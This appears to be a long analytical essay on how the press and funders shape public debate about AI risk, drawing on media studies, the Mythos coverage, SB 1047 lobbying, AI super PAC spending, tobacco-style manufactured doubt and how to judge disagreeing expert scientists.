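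João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the researchers found less hype than critics of the press allege, but journalists at all three papers treated AI's impact as inevitable, with only its course uncertain. The journalists often compared AI to nuclear weapons. Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability served big technology companies, and that the papers should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing AI.

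In early 2024 the *New York Times* still relied heavily on industry sources. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of its articles from January to March and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Reporters called industry figures "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and they tended to present critics from outside the industry as contrarians, whatever those critics had said. Readers may therefore have given less weight to some of the best-qualified independent voices. Barakat, who works for a firm that studies the politics of technology, doesn't say how many articles she analysed, so it's hard to know how far to trust the 67 percent.

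*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts which AI risks reporters covered in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms in 12,385 articles, after checking its classifications against a sample they had coded by hand. Economic, social and environmental harms were the most common in the United States and South Africa, while misuse by malicious people was the most common in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. AI safety failures and limitations appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. In that category, left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards on chatbots, and right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls, so it probably has few from newspapers like the three that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

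The figures for 2025 are narrower in scope. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 percent of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies positive. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm Carma, analysed 12,000 articles from 37 markets. OpenAI got 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic got 4 percent despite its emphasis on safety. This is some evidence that a company can't easily win press attention by talking about risk, though OpenAI also had a much better-known product.

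### Why the results seem to conflict

Industry was the largest group of sources in Britain in 2018 and in the *New York Times* in 2024, yet other researchers found caution in 2021–22 and growing alarm in 2023. These findings are compatible because reporters can quote a company often without believing it. A reporter who investigates a company has to print its reply. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 155 cited someone from a business, and 30 percent of those still stressed costs. People in the industry also disagree about the danger, but Barakat's count would have put Yann LeCun, then at Meta, in the same category as an Anthropic employee who fears extinction.

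Studies also need to count hype about benefits and hype about danger separately, because a newspaper can print a lot of both or little of either. Vicsek and colleagues looked for extravagant promises, while Ryazanov and colleagues looked for danger. Suppose one article predicts that AI will cure every disease by 2030 and another predicts that it will kill everyone by then. On a scale from positive to negative, they average out to neutral, though both make enormous claims about what AI can do. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which finds North American stories more cautionary than those elsewhere, used such a scale, with a language model labelling each story positive, negative or neutral.

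Cautious coverage is not always accurate either. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations" for AI, and ChatGPT came out the same year. The researchers had good reason to complain about exaggerated marketing, but a reader who concluded that progress was about to slow would have been badly wrong.

### Extinction claims and the replies to them

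Warnings of extinction do not seem to crowd other subjects out of the news, despite some critics' complaints. The best count of such warnings, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers news from 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI, 7.24 percent (roughly 1,180) mentioned existential risk, while about half mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception. The articles that mentioned existential risk were less than 3 percent of all the AI articles in the collection. Right-wing outlets mentioned it in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI harms or risks, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets.

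These numbers are rough, because GPT-4o was less reliable at this task than in the six-country study. The researchers checked its work on 1,060 harms and found that it had put 14.6 percent in a clearly wrong category. Coverage also comes in bursts, which don't show up in an average over nearly three years. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database in June 2023 and found more than 2,000 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk".

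Both counts include articles that reject the danger. An article that quoted only LeCun, dismissing extinction, would count as a mention of existential risk, as would one that repeated a warning unchallenged. To measure whether warnings meet rebuttal, researchers would have to record who makes each claim, whether a qualified person disputes it in the same article, and whether that person answers the reasons given for it. Horvathova gets closer in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, by asking who promotes the idea of extinction in British news and whose voices are missing. She uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects power, which is better suited to interpreting articles than to estimating how many include a rebuttal.

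The press does publish rebuttals. *Big bang, low bar* describes two from 2023. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later the *Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared its believers to a religion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that such criticism is common in the popular media but has had little rigorous treatment in academic work. The comparison with religion, for example, only describes the people who are worried and doesn't answer their argument.

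### How reporters handled Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a careful reporter could attribute the claims to the company, ask an outside expert, look for independent evidence and return to the story later. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, published more than a week after the announcement, does the first three fairly well. It attributes to Anthropic the claim that the model is generally better than most human hackers, reports AISI's test results and explains that the test network had very weak defences.

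The article's two outside experts described Mythos in less alarming terms than the headlines did. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech said that many cybersecurity professors considered it "pretty much what was expected". Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but compared AISI's test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. They said alarm spreads easily in their field because security officers and vendors have good reason to stress the worst case, and organizations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. Even so, the article states as fact that Mythos found critical faults in every widely used operating system and browser, a claim that outsiders mostly could not yet check.

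Other articles varied in how they attributed claims about Mythos. The Week's *The fear over Anthropic’s new AI model Mythos* says that the company "has claimed" the model is too advanced for release. The Greek newspaper To Vima warned readers that very little about how Mythos works was verified, but added, "We know what it can do." It doubted what was known about the model's design but not the claims about its abilities, which mattered far more to anyone worried about hacking. Aadeetya (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is causing havoc*, called it "a scary model" in his own words on 1 May, about two weeks after AISI had published results he could have cited to show how scary it was.

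Some writers raised fears that went well beyond hacking. The Day's *New AI tool that's scaring its creators*, a news article for schools, opens with the question "Will humans lose control?" and mentions fears for "our species". An expert who confirmed every software flaw Anthropic had announced would still not know whether humans will lose control of AI.

Thomas Friedman wrote in the *New York Times* that Anthropic's decision was a "terrifying warning sign" and that superintelligent AI was arriving faster than expected, "at least in this area". In the passage Newport quotes, Friedman warned that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack major infrastructure. AISI's April test, on a small and undefended network, supported a much weaker claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus said Friedman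 had "panicked" and pointed readers to objections by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. AISI's December results make Friedman look more right about where the technology was heading than about Mythos itself.

The Decoder returned to the story in May to report AISI's second round of tests. Anyone who read only the first articles would have missed those results and the later counts of confirmed flaws. According to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon thinks journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value. The Mythos articles only partly support this, and a handful of examples can't show how common each kind of coverage was.

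### Does reading about extinction distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the distraction argument, which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna also make. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups.

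Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, which could easily be chance. The margin of error includes a drop of about 0.2 points, but not one as large as 0.42. So a few alarming headlines probably do little or nothing to reduce people's concern about present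 harms.

The experiments reveal less about governments and funders. A participant can rate every harm as serious, but a legislature has limited time and a charity has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. To show that institutions are distracted, critics would need to establish several things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* asks, for example, whether AI companies steer debate towards future risks, whether warnings of extinction cause them to do so, and whether this takes attention away from present harms.

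### Indexing when powerful people disagree

Indexing predicts that reporters keep to the range of views held by powerful people. If so, coverage of AI should be more varied than coverage of Iraq was, because officials and companies openly disagree about AI. The articles from 2021–22 fit this prediction. AI's drawbacks dominated 63 percent of those that cited a politician or government source, compared with 30 percent of those that cited a business source.

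But officials appeared in only 35 of the 208 articles, while people from businesses appeared in 155. Officials had been the majority of sources in FAIR's count before the Iraq War. Notes on *AI hype in journalism*, a 2026 article in *Digital Journalism*, report that journalists relied on government officials and administrators in earlier coverage of automation, but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI". This fits the broader version of indexing, in which reporters follow powerful people whether or not they hold public office.

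Indexing could also explain the sense of inevitability that Magalhães and Smit found. Companies and governments may argue about who should build AI and under what rules while agreeing that somebody will. Reporters who kept to the range of that debate would seldom quote anyone who wanted to stop AI from being built. Activists of any kind appeared in eight of the 208 articles.

The theory is less useful for explaining why some *New York Times* reporters added their own objections when they had quoted only a product's makers. It also explains little about social media, where Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience in September 2026 even though he had just given up whatever influence he had at Anthropic.

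A better test would track news coverage of individual technical objections, such as Davi Ottenheimer's about the Firefox exploits. If indexing holds, reporters would largely ignore such an objection until a senator or the head of a rival company repeated it.

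## Spending records: who pays for doubt and who pays for warnings

An objection that no senator or company head has taken up can still reach the public if somebody pays to spread it. If the maker of a dangerous product can keep a few qualified people disagreeing in public, most of the audience will conclude that the experts are divided and that it is too early to act, even if the maker never wins the scientific argument. A viewer who sees one scientist from each side on television can't tell whether the field is split evenly or 99 to 1. Money can therefore cause a reverse marketplace failure by making public evidence of a real danger look like one opinion among several.

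### How the tobacco industry made a debate

*Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Oreskes and Conway (2010), traces this method from cigarettes to global warming. The method began after *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the carton" in 1952 and demand for cigarettes fell. The heads of the biggest tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it.

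In 1954 the tobacco companies bought a full page in more than 400 newspapers for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they promised to put people's health before their business. They also set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists as advisers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that by 1986 the council was boasting of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

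Most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous. They favoured studies that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, which made it more useful to the companies. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had accepted the council's grants.

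According to Oreskes and Conway, the companies then used opinion polls to plan how to get this doubt to the public, sent booklets to doctors, reporters and politicians, and persuaded the press that responsible journalists had to present both sides. Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous links to tobacco who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. In a 1969 document, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces in part, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best way to compete with the facts about smoking and disease that the public already knew.

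Outsiders learned most of this from leaks and lawsuits. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on confidential memos, some from an anonymous source. In 1998, forty-four years after the "Frank Statement", a legal settlement dissolved the council and two similar bodies, and in 2006 a judge barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

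### Baum's warning

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued that companies could use scepticism about superintelligence in the same way. He distinguished scepticism meant to improve understanding of the subject from politicized scepticism, which serves another goal, such as keeping a profitable product free of regulation. He admitted that one person can have both motives.

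Baum found only hints of politicized scepticism at the time. Some AI researchers remembered how earlier hype had led to funding cuts and wanted to protect their field's reputation. A few executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, had dismissed the danger. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, and most of the sceptics he discussed had no apparent ties to industry.

He expected a campaign, if one came, to work unusually well. The people who know the technology best also build it, whereas the scientists who studied smoking and cancer weren't the ones growing tobacco. Many computer scientists had doubted superintelligence for decades without anyone paying them to, so a company would find plenty of persuasive allies. The danger is also harder to prove or rule out than the danger of smoking, because nobody can test a superintelligent system before it exists. Companies such as Facebook and Google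 also influence what much of the public reads.

Events since 2018 support part of this. Experts still disagree widely in surveys, and AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on politics. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics. But the tobacco companies publicly denied a danger they privately accepted, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

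Baum also allowed for the possibility that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. A theory that can explain both denial and warning is hard to test. The best evidence against it would be a company supporting binding rules that would cost it a good deal.

Another difference makes AI companies' influence harder to detect. The tobacco industry had to create a dispute where the evidence mostly pointed one way, whereas the dispute over superintelligence already exists. A company only has to help some honest sceptics reach a larger audience, without changing what they argue.

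### The campaign against SB 1047

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 came closer to Baum's scenario than anything before it. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It later also covered versions fine-tuned, or adapted with further training, for more than $10 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. They would also have had to publish a redacted safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any covered model they controlled.

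The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up incubator Y Combinator led the opposition to the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the opposition campaign, describes how a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to speak against the bill.

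Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) checked four of the opponents' claims against the text.

| Opponents' claim | What the bill provided | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from full or practical certainty | Changed the standard to "reasonable care" |
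| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury, which requires a statement the person knows to be false | Replaced perjury with civil liability |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, because developers can't control copies they have released | From June, the rule covered copies the developer controlled, but one clause still referred to any "covered model" | Limited that clause to models the developer controls |
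| The bill would burden start-ups, small businesses and academics | Duties only for developers above the thresholds for computing power and cost | Kept high thresholds |

Brookings calls the claim about open-source AI ambiguous and the other three claims misrepresentations. It concedes that the bill would have discouraged some open releases. People could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless. Li's worry therefore had some basis even after the amendments.

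The false claims probably helped remove the "reasonable assurance" standard. But Brookings considers another change the most significant, and Anthropic, a lab that warns about AI, had asked for it. That change barred the state's attorney general from suing over careless safety practices unless serious harm had happened or was imminent. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024, and the narrower SB 53 came later.

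In his veto message, Newsom said he wanted policy to rest on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider such demands part of a "Deny and Delay Playbook". They ask readers to guess the sources of three calls for more evidence before acting: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter by members of Congress against SB 1047.

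The resemblance proves little, because an honest person who thought the evidence was weak would use the same words. Casper and colleagues make the better argument that some regulation produces evidence. SB 1047 would have required audits and published safety plans, so people who rejected the whole bill because too little was known about the danger also rejected a way to learn more.

### Money in the 2026 elections

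In August 2025, opponents of strict regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded it, and a16z was among the founding donors. A rival network, Public First, wants tighter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. In 2025, Meta also set up its own committees to support state politicians who favour light regulation, and promised the committees tens of millions of dollars.

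Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42 percent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June but said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The networks then became more cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become with voters, who were angry about data centres and worried about jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left.

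The AI networks lost their largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious interest in that reading.

Super PACs' own claims of success need the same caution. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI ones. Its spokesman advertised a win rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. According to White, crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million in total. Crypto groups spent $170 million of that, which leaves roughly $80 million for the AI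 groups.

This spending differs from manufactured doubt because it can work without changing voters' minds about whether AI is dangerous. A super PAC can defeat a candidate with advertisements on any subject. It can also influence politicians it never targets, if they fear it might spend against them next time. A legislature could then fail to act on a danger that most of its members believed was real.

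### Who pays university researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found enough information on 149, and 77 of those (52 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from a big technology company. Of the 33 who had written about the ethics of AI, 19 (58 percent) had received one.

The overall share would be 29 percent if none of the missing professors had received such money, and 73 percent if all of them had. One small award years ago also counts the same as continuous support. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to influence anyone, because no lawsuit has produced the kind of documents that exposed the tobacco industry. They think money can shape research without that intention, since professors who need grants will propose projects that a company might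 like.

A newer study counts papers instead of people and gets a much lower number. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that about 10 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged industry funding. That is a minimum because it leaves out undisclosed funding. Twelve percent of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2 percent of those with no funding. The funding may have brought these papers more attention, or the companies may have funded the best researchers.

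The best evidence on undisclosed ties comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in leading journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules covered, but only 20 percent of the articles revealed a tie. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found that some authors disclosed industry funding but still declared no competing interests, and suggested that they thought the money was irrelevant.

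Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern could help the companies by directing attention to users' behaviour instead of the companies' products. But the companies may just have funded people who already studied users.

None of these studies shows that industry money makes AI researchers play down the risk of extinction. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is some evidence against this, because the median estimate was the same for respondents in universities and in industry. If industry money made researchers more doubtful, the companies' own employees should have been the most doubtful. The comparison is imperfect because many of the academics had probably taken company money too.

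### Who pays for warnings

Rich donors who fear AI have paid for much of the research on its dangers. The best known is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week forecasting study, and backers of effective altruism, a movement it has close ties to, helped pay for Grace's survey. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

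The money also reaches government and the press. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from some of the same donors, pays for reporters to work at established news organizations.

Shared funding can make evidence look more independent than it is. A senator might hear about the danger from an adviser, then read a survey, a forecast and a news article that seem to confirm it, without knowing that the same circle of donors helped pay for all four. Each might still be accurate. But people who share a funder may also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no connection to each other.

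The donors have also paid for results that don't help their cause. For example, the organizers of the forecasting study published the sceptics' very low estimates of the danger. The tobacco council's lawyers would have refused to fund a study if they had expected its results to be equally unwelcome.

The European Environment Agency points out that any interest group can sponsor, publish and criticize research, but that industry can more easily afford to. The imbalance is smaller in the AI debate than it was over tobacco, because billionaires fund some of the people who warn about AI and one of those people runs a frontier lab. Anthropic's support for regulation might be sincere, or the company might expect rules to burden its smaller rivals more. Its part in weakening SB 1047 doesn't settle its motive. A company trying to hold back competitors might have preferred a stricter bill, but asking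 for a weaker one is also what a company would do if it wanted only the appearance of regulation.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Readers can seldom find out what a person privately believes, but they can look at how that person argues. Four tests help with this, and they apply equally to people paid to raise alarm and people paid to raise doubt.

*Disclosed funding.* Honest people usually tell readers who pays them. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy omitted business affiliations for five of its seventeen authors, including Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the companies. Leading the Future did worse by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says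 violates disclosure rules. Forgetful academics and paid propagandists can both fail to disclose their funding, so a missing disclosure is only a reason to look closer.

Formal models show that a partisan can mislead people by sharing only the true results that suit one side. Readers should look for all the results, including the failures.

Some people ask for one kind of proof and then, once they get it, ask for another. In 1991 the physicist Fred Singer, who denied that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, complained that a scientific panel had relied on ground measurements instead of satellites. The satellites had shown an even larger loss, but the panel had set that figure aside because the instruments were wearing out. Oreskes and Conway suspect that Singer would also have attacked the panel if it had used the satellite data. The best protection is to ask critics beforehand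 what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, agreed on what would count against their own view.

Singer and others argued that much of the chlorine in the upper atmosphere came from volcanoes. In 1993 the chemist Sherwood Rowland answered this in detail. A large eruption in 1982 had raised the amount of hydrogen chloride there by less than 10 percent, and a bigger one in 1991 had raised it by even less. Yet levels had climbed steadily between the two, when no volcano erupted explosively. Singer still repeated the claim the following March. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said he got his view of ozone from "reading people like Fred Singer". Weeks later Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone.

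The claim that SB 1047 would expose start-ups to criminal liability does fairly badly on these tests. Wiener had answered it in July 2024, pointing out that good-faith mistakes aren't perjury. In a reply to him, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was open about its interest as a manager of investments in nearly 100 AI companies, but its evidence was selective. It noted that some start-ups had raised more than $100 million, which doesn't mean they spent that much training one model. It also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many start-ups under the law, although cheaper computing would make it harder for a model to reach the $100 million threshold.

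Andreessen Horowitz repeated its claim about perjury but also answered Wiener. It accepted that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, then argued that company officers would have to swear to vague predictions and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. That worry is reasonable, and much weaker than the claim Y Combinator promoted, that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The letter looks like one-sided lobbying by a firm that openly stood to lose money and, unlike the tobacco companies, didn't use scientists to conceal its role.

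Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 does better. Everyone knew the company had made the model and hoped to sell it. Its evidence was somewhat selective, because the announcement emphasized the number of successful attacks on Firefox more than the small number of flaws behind them. But Anthropic committed itself to a standard in advance by publishing hashes of its undisclosed findings. AISI's tests largely supported Anthropic's central claim, so the company had no refutation to ignore.

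### Paid people can be right

Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe take no money from the industry, and the arguments of those who do may still be correct. Google, however, dismissed a watchdog group's criticism because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this as a sign that Google believes money distorts research, but Google would still have had to show what was wrong with the criticism.

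Readers can check a sceptic's published argument about AI, whoever paid for it, just as the tobacco companies' lawyers could check the historian Allan Brandt's testimony against the companies. Brandt told the court that the American government was paying him $350 an hour, so a tobacco company could have called him a hired critic. But he had already published more than fifteen peer-reviewed articles on the history of smoking, and the lawyers could compare his account with the companies' own documents. Readers can't find missing evidence this way. Even a careful reading of the tobacco council's 2,600 papers would not have revealed which studies its lawyers had refused to pay for.

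## Celebrity scientists: what a famous name adds to a warning or a denial

A celebrity scientist is one whose public fame gives their views weight beyond their published work. Fame matters because most people, unlike a lawyer who can spend weeks checking an expert's argument for a tobacco trial, hear a sentence or two on the news and decide whether to trust the speaker. The AI debate has several celebrity scientists, and the best known disagree with one another.

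Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction and LeCun rejects the warning, so a listener cannot use the award to decide whom to believe.

### Visible scientists

In August 1972 Rae Goodell, then writing her dissertation, asked 24 science writers which scientists were most visible to the public. *The most visible of the scientists* reports that 19 named Barry Commoner, 14 named Paul Ehrlich, and 10 each named the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the chemist Linus Pauling. Goodell found that such scientists owed their fame less to their discoveries than to their part in political controversies. They spoke well, understood what reporters needed and did not mind conflict. Most already had solid reputations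 in research.

Declan Fahy, who wrote a book on celebrity scientists, describes a later stage in which the press also covers scientists' personalities and private lives, and their names help sell books. Colleagues often suspect that popular scientists are weak scientists. Science Friday's *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’*, which draws on Fahy's book, shows that this suspicion was unfair to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had 500 publications over his career, about one a month. Fame is therefore not a sign of bad science, but reporters also ask famous scientists about subjects they have never studied.

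### Outside their own field

Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested this and found that vitamin C did not work as he had said. Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness, while vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign for vitamin C.

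In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an expert in one field who passes judgment in another without the competence to do so (Ballantyne, 2019). He says expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a newcomer may lack either. He objects to people holding confident opinions about subjects outside their own, but not to their investigating them.

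Trespassing is hard to avoid when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers have drawn on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction is the same kind of question.

Ballantyne examines three excuses experts give for trespassing on another field: that the field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, and that their skills carry over. He thinks these excuses seldom work, though the third sometimes does. In a 1941 study, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. The principle applied equally well at the new depth. Ballantyne warns that people often fail to notice when their skills don't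 carry over.

Other writers are more forgiving. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they need to know when to defer, and to whom. A post on Noahpinion, *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. This is a serious problem for AI risk because no established field covers the whole subject. Safety researchers could draw the boundary in a way that excludes most of their critics, and professors of machine learning could draw it to exclude many safety researchers.

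### Five ways to choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how people who cannot judge a subject themselves can still choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what third parties think of each expert's competence, including degrees and other credentials;
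- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's past record of being right.

A listener who can't check technical claims may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of who knows more. Speed and polish are weaker evidence, since a good coach can teach both.

On bias, he cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies paid for by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those paid for by drug companies. An entire field can also exaggerate its results to attract money, which is much harder for an outsider to detect because all the available experts share the bias. AI companies and AI safety groups both find it easier to raise money if people believe AI will soon be very powerful.

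Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right earns the trust of people who can't follow the calculations.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Credentials don't distinguish the three. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) notes, but that prize was for his work on neural networks too, so treating it as a second qualification mostly counts the same achievement twice. The two-to-one majority among them also means little, because surveys find thousands of researchers spread across the whole range of opinion.

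LeCun's interests are a weak reason to discount his view. He led AI research at Meta in 2023, while Hinton and Bengio signed that year's statement on extinction risk as university professors. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, so working for an AI company doesn't determine a person's view of the risk. Scientists on both sides also have reputations to protect, since anyone famous for a warning or for dismissing it would find it embarrassing to change position.

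Listeners can compare how Bengio and LeCun argued on opposite sides of the Munk Debate. They should look for unanswered objections and ignore the result, because LeCun's side could have gained votes just by speaking better.

All three were right about neural networks, so their best-known success gives listeners no reason to trust one over the others. Their forecasts about AI might, if they are precise enough. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Bengio said that frontier AI "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". The word "could" makes this forecast almost impossible to get wrong. Even a firm forecast would test only his judgment of what AI will be able to do, and listeners have to decide whom to believe about extinction before they can see who was right.

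The prediction that AI will kill everyone depends on several questions, and the laureates are more qualified to answer some than others. They know as much as anyone about what neural networks can learn. Whether developers can reliably control a very capable one is also partly a technical question, but Field found that expertise in AI doesn't guarantee familiarity with the research on controlling it. Whether companies would put such a system in charge of important infrastructure depends on business and politics, and whether it could then kill everyone depends partly on biology and military defence.

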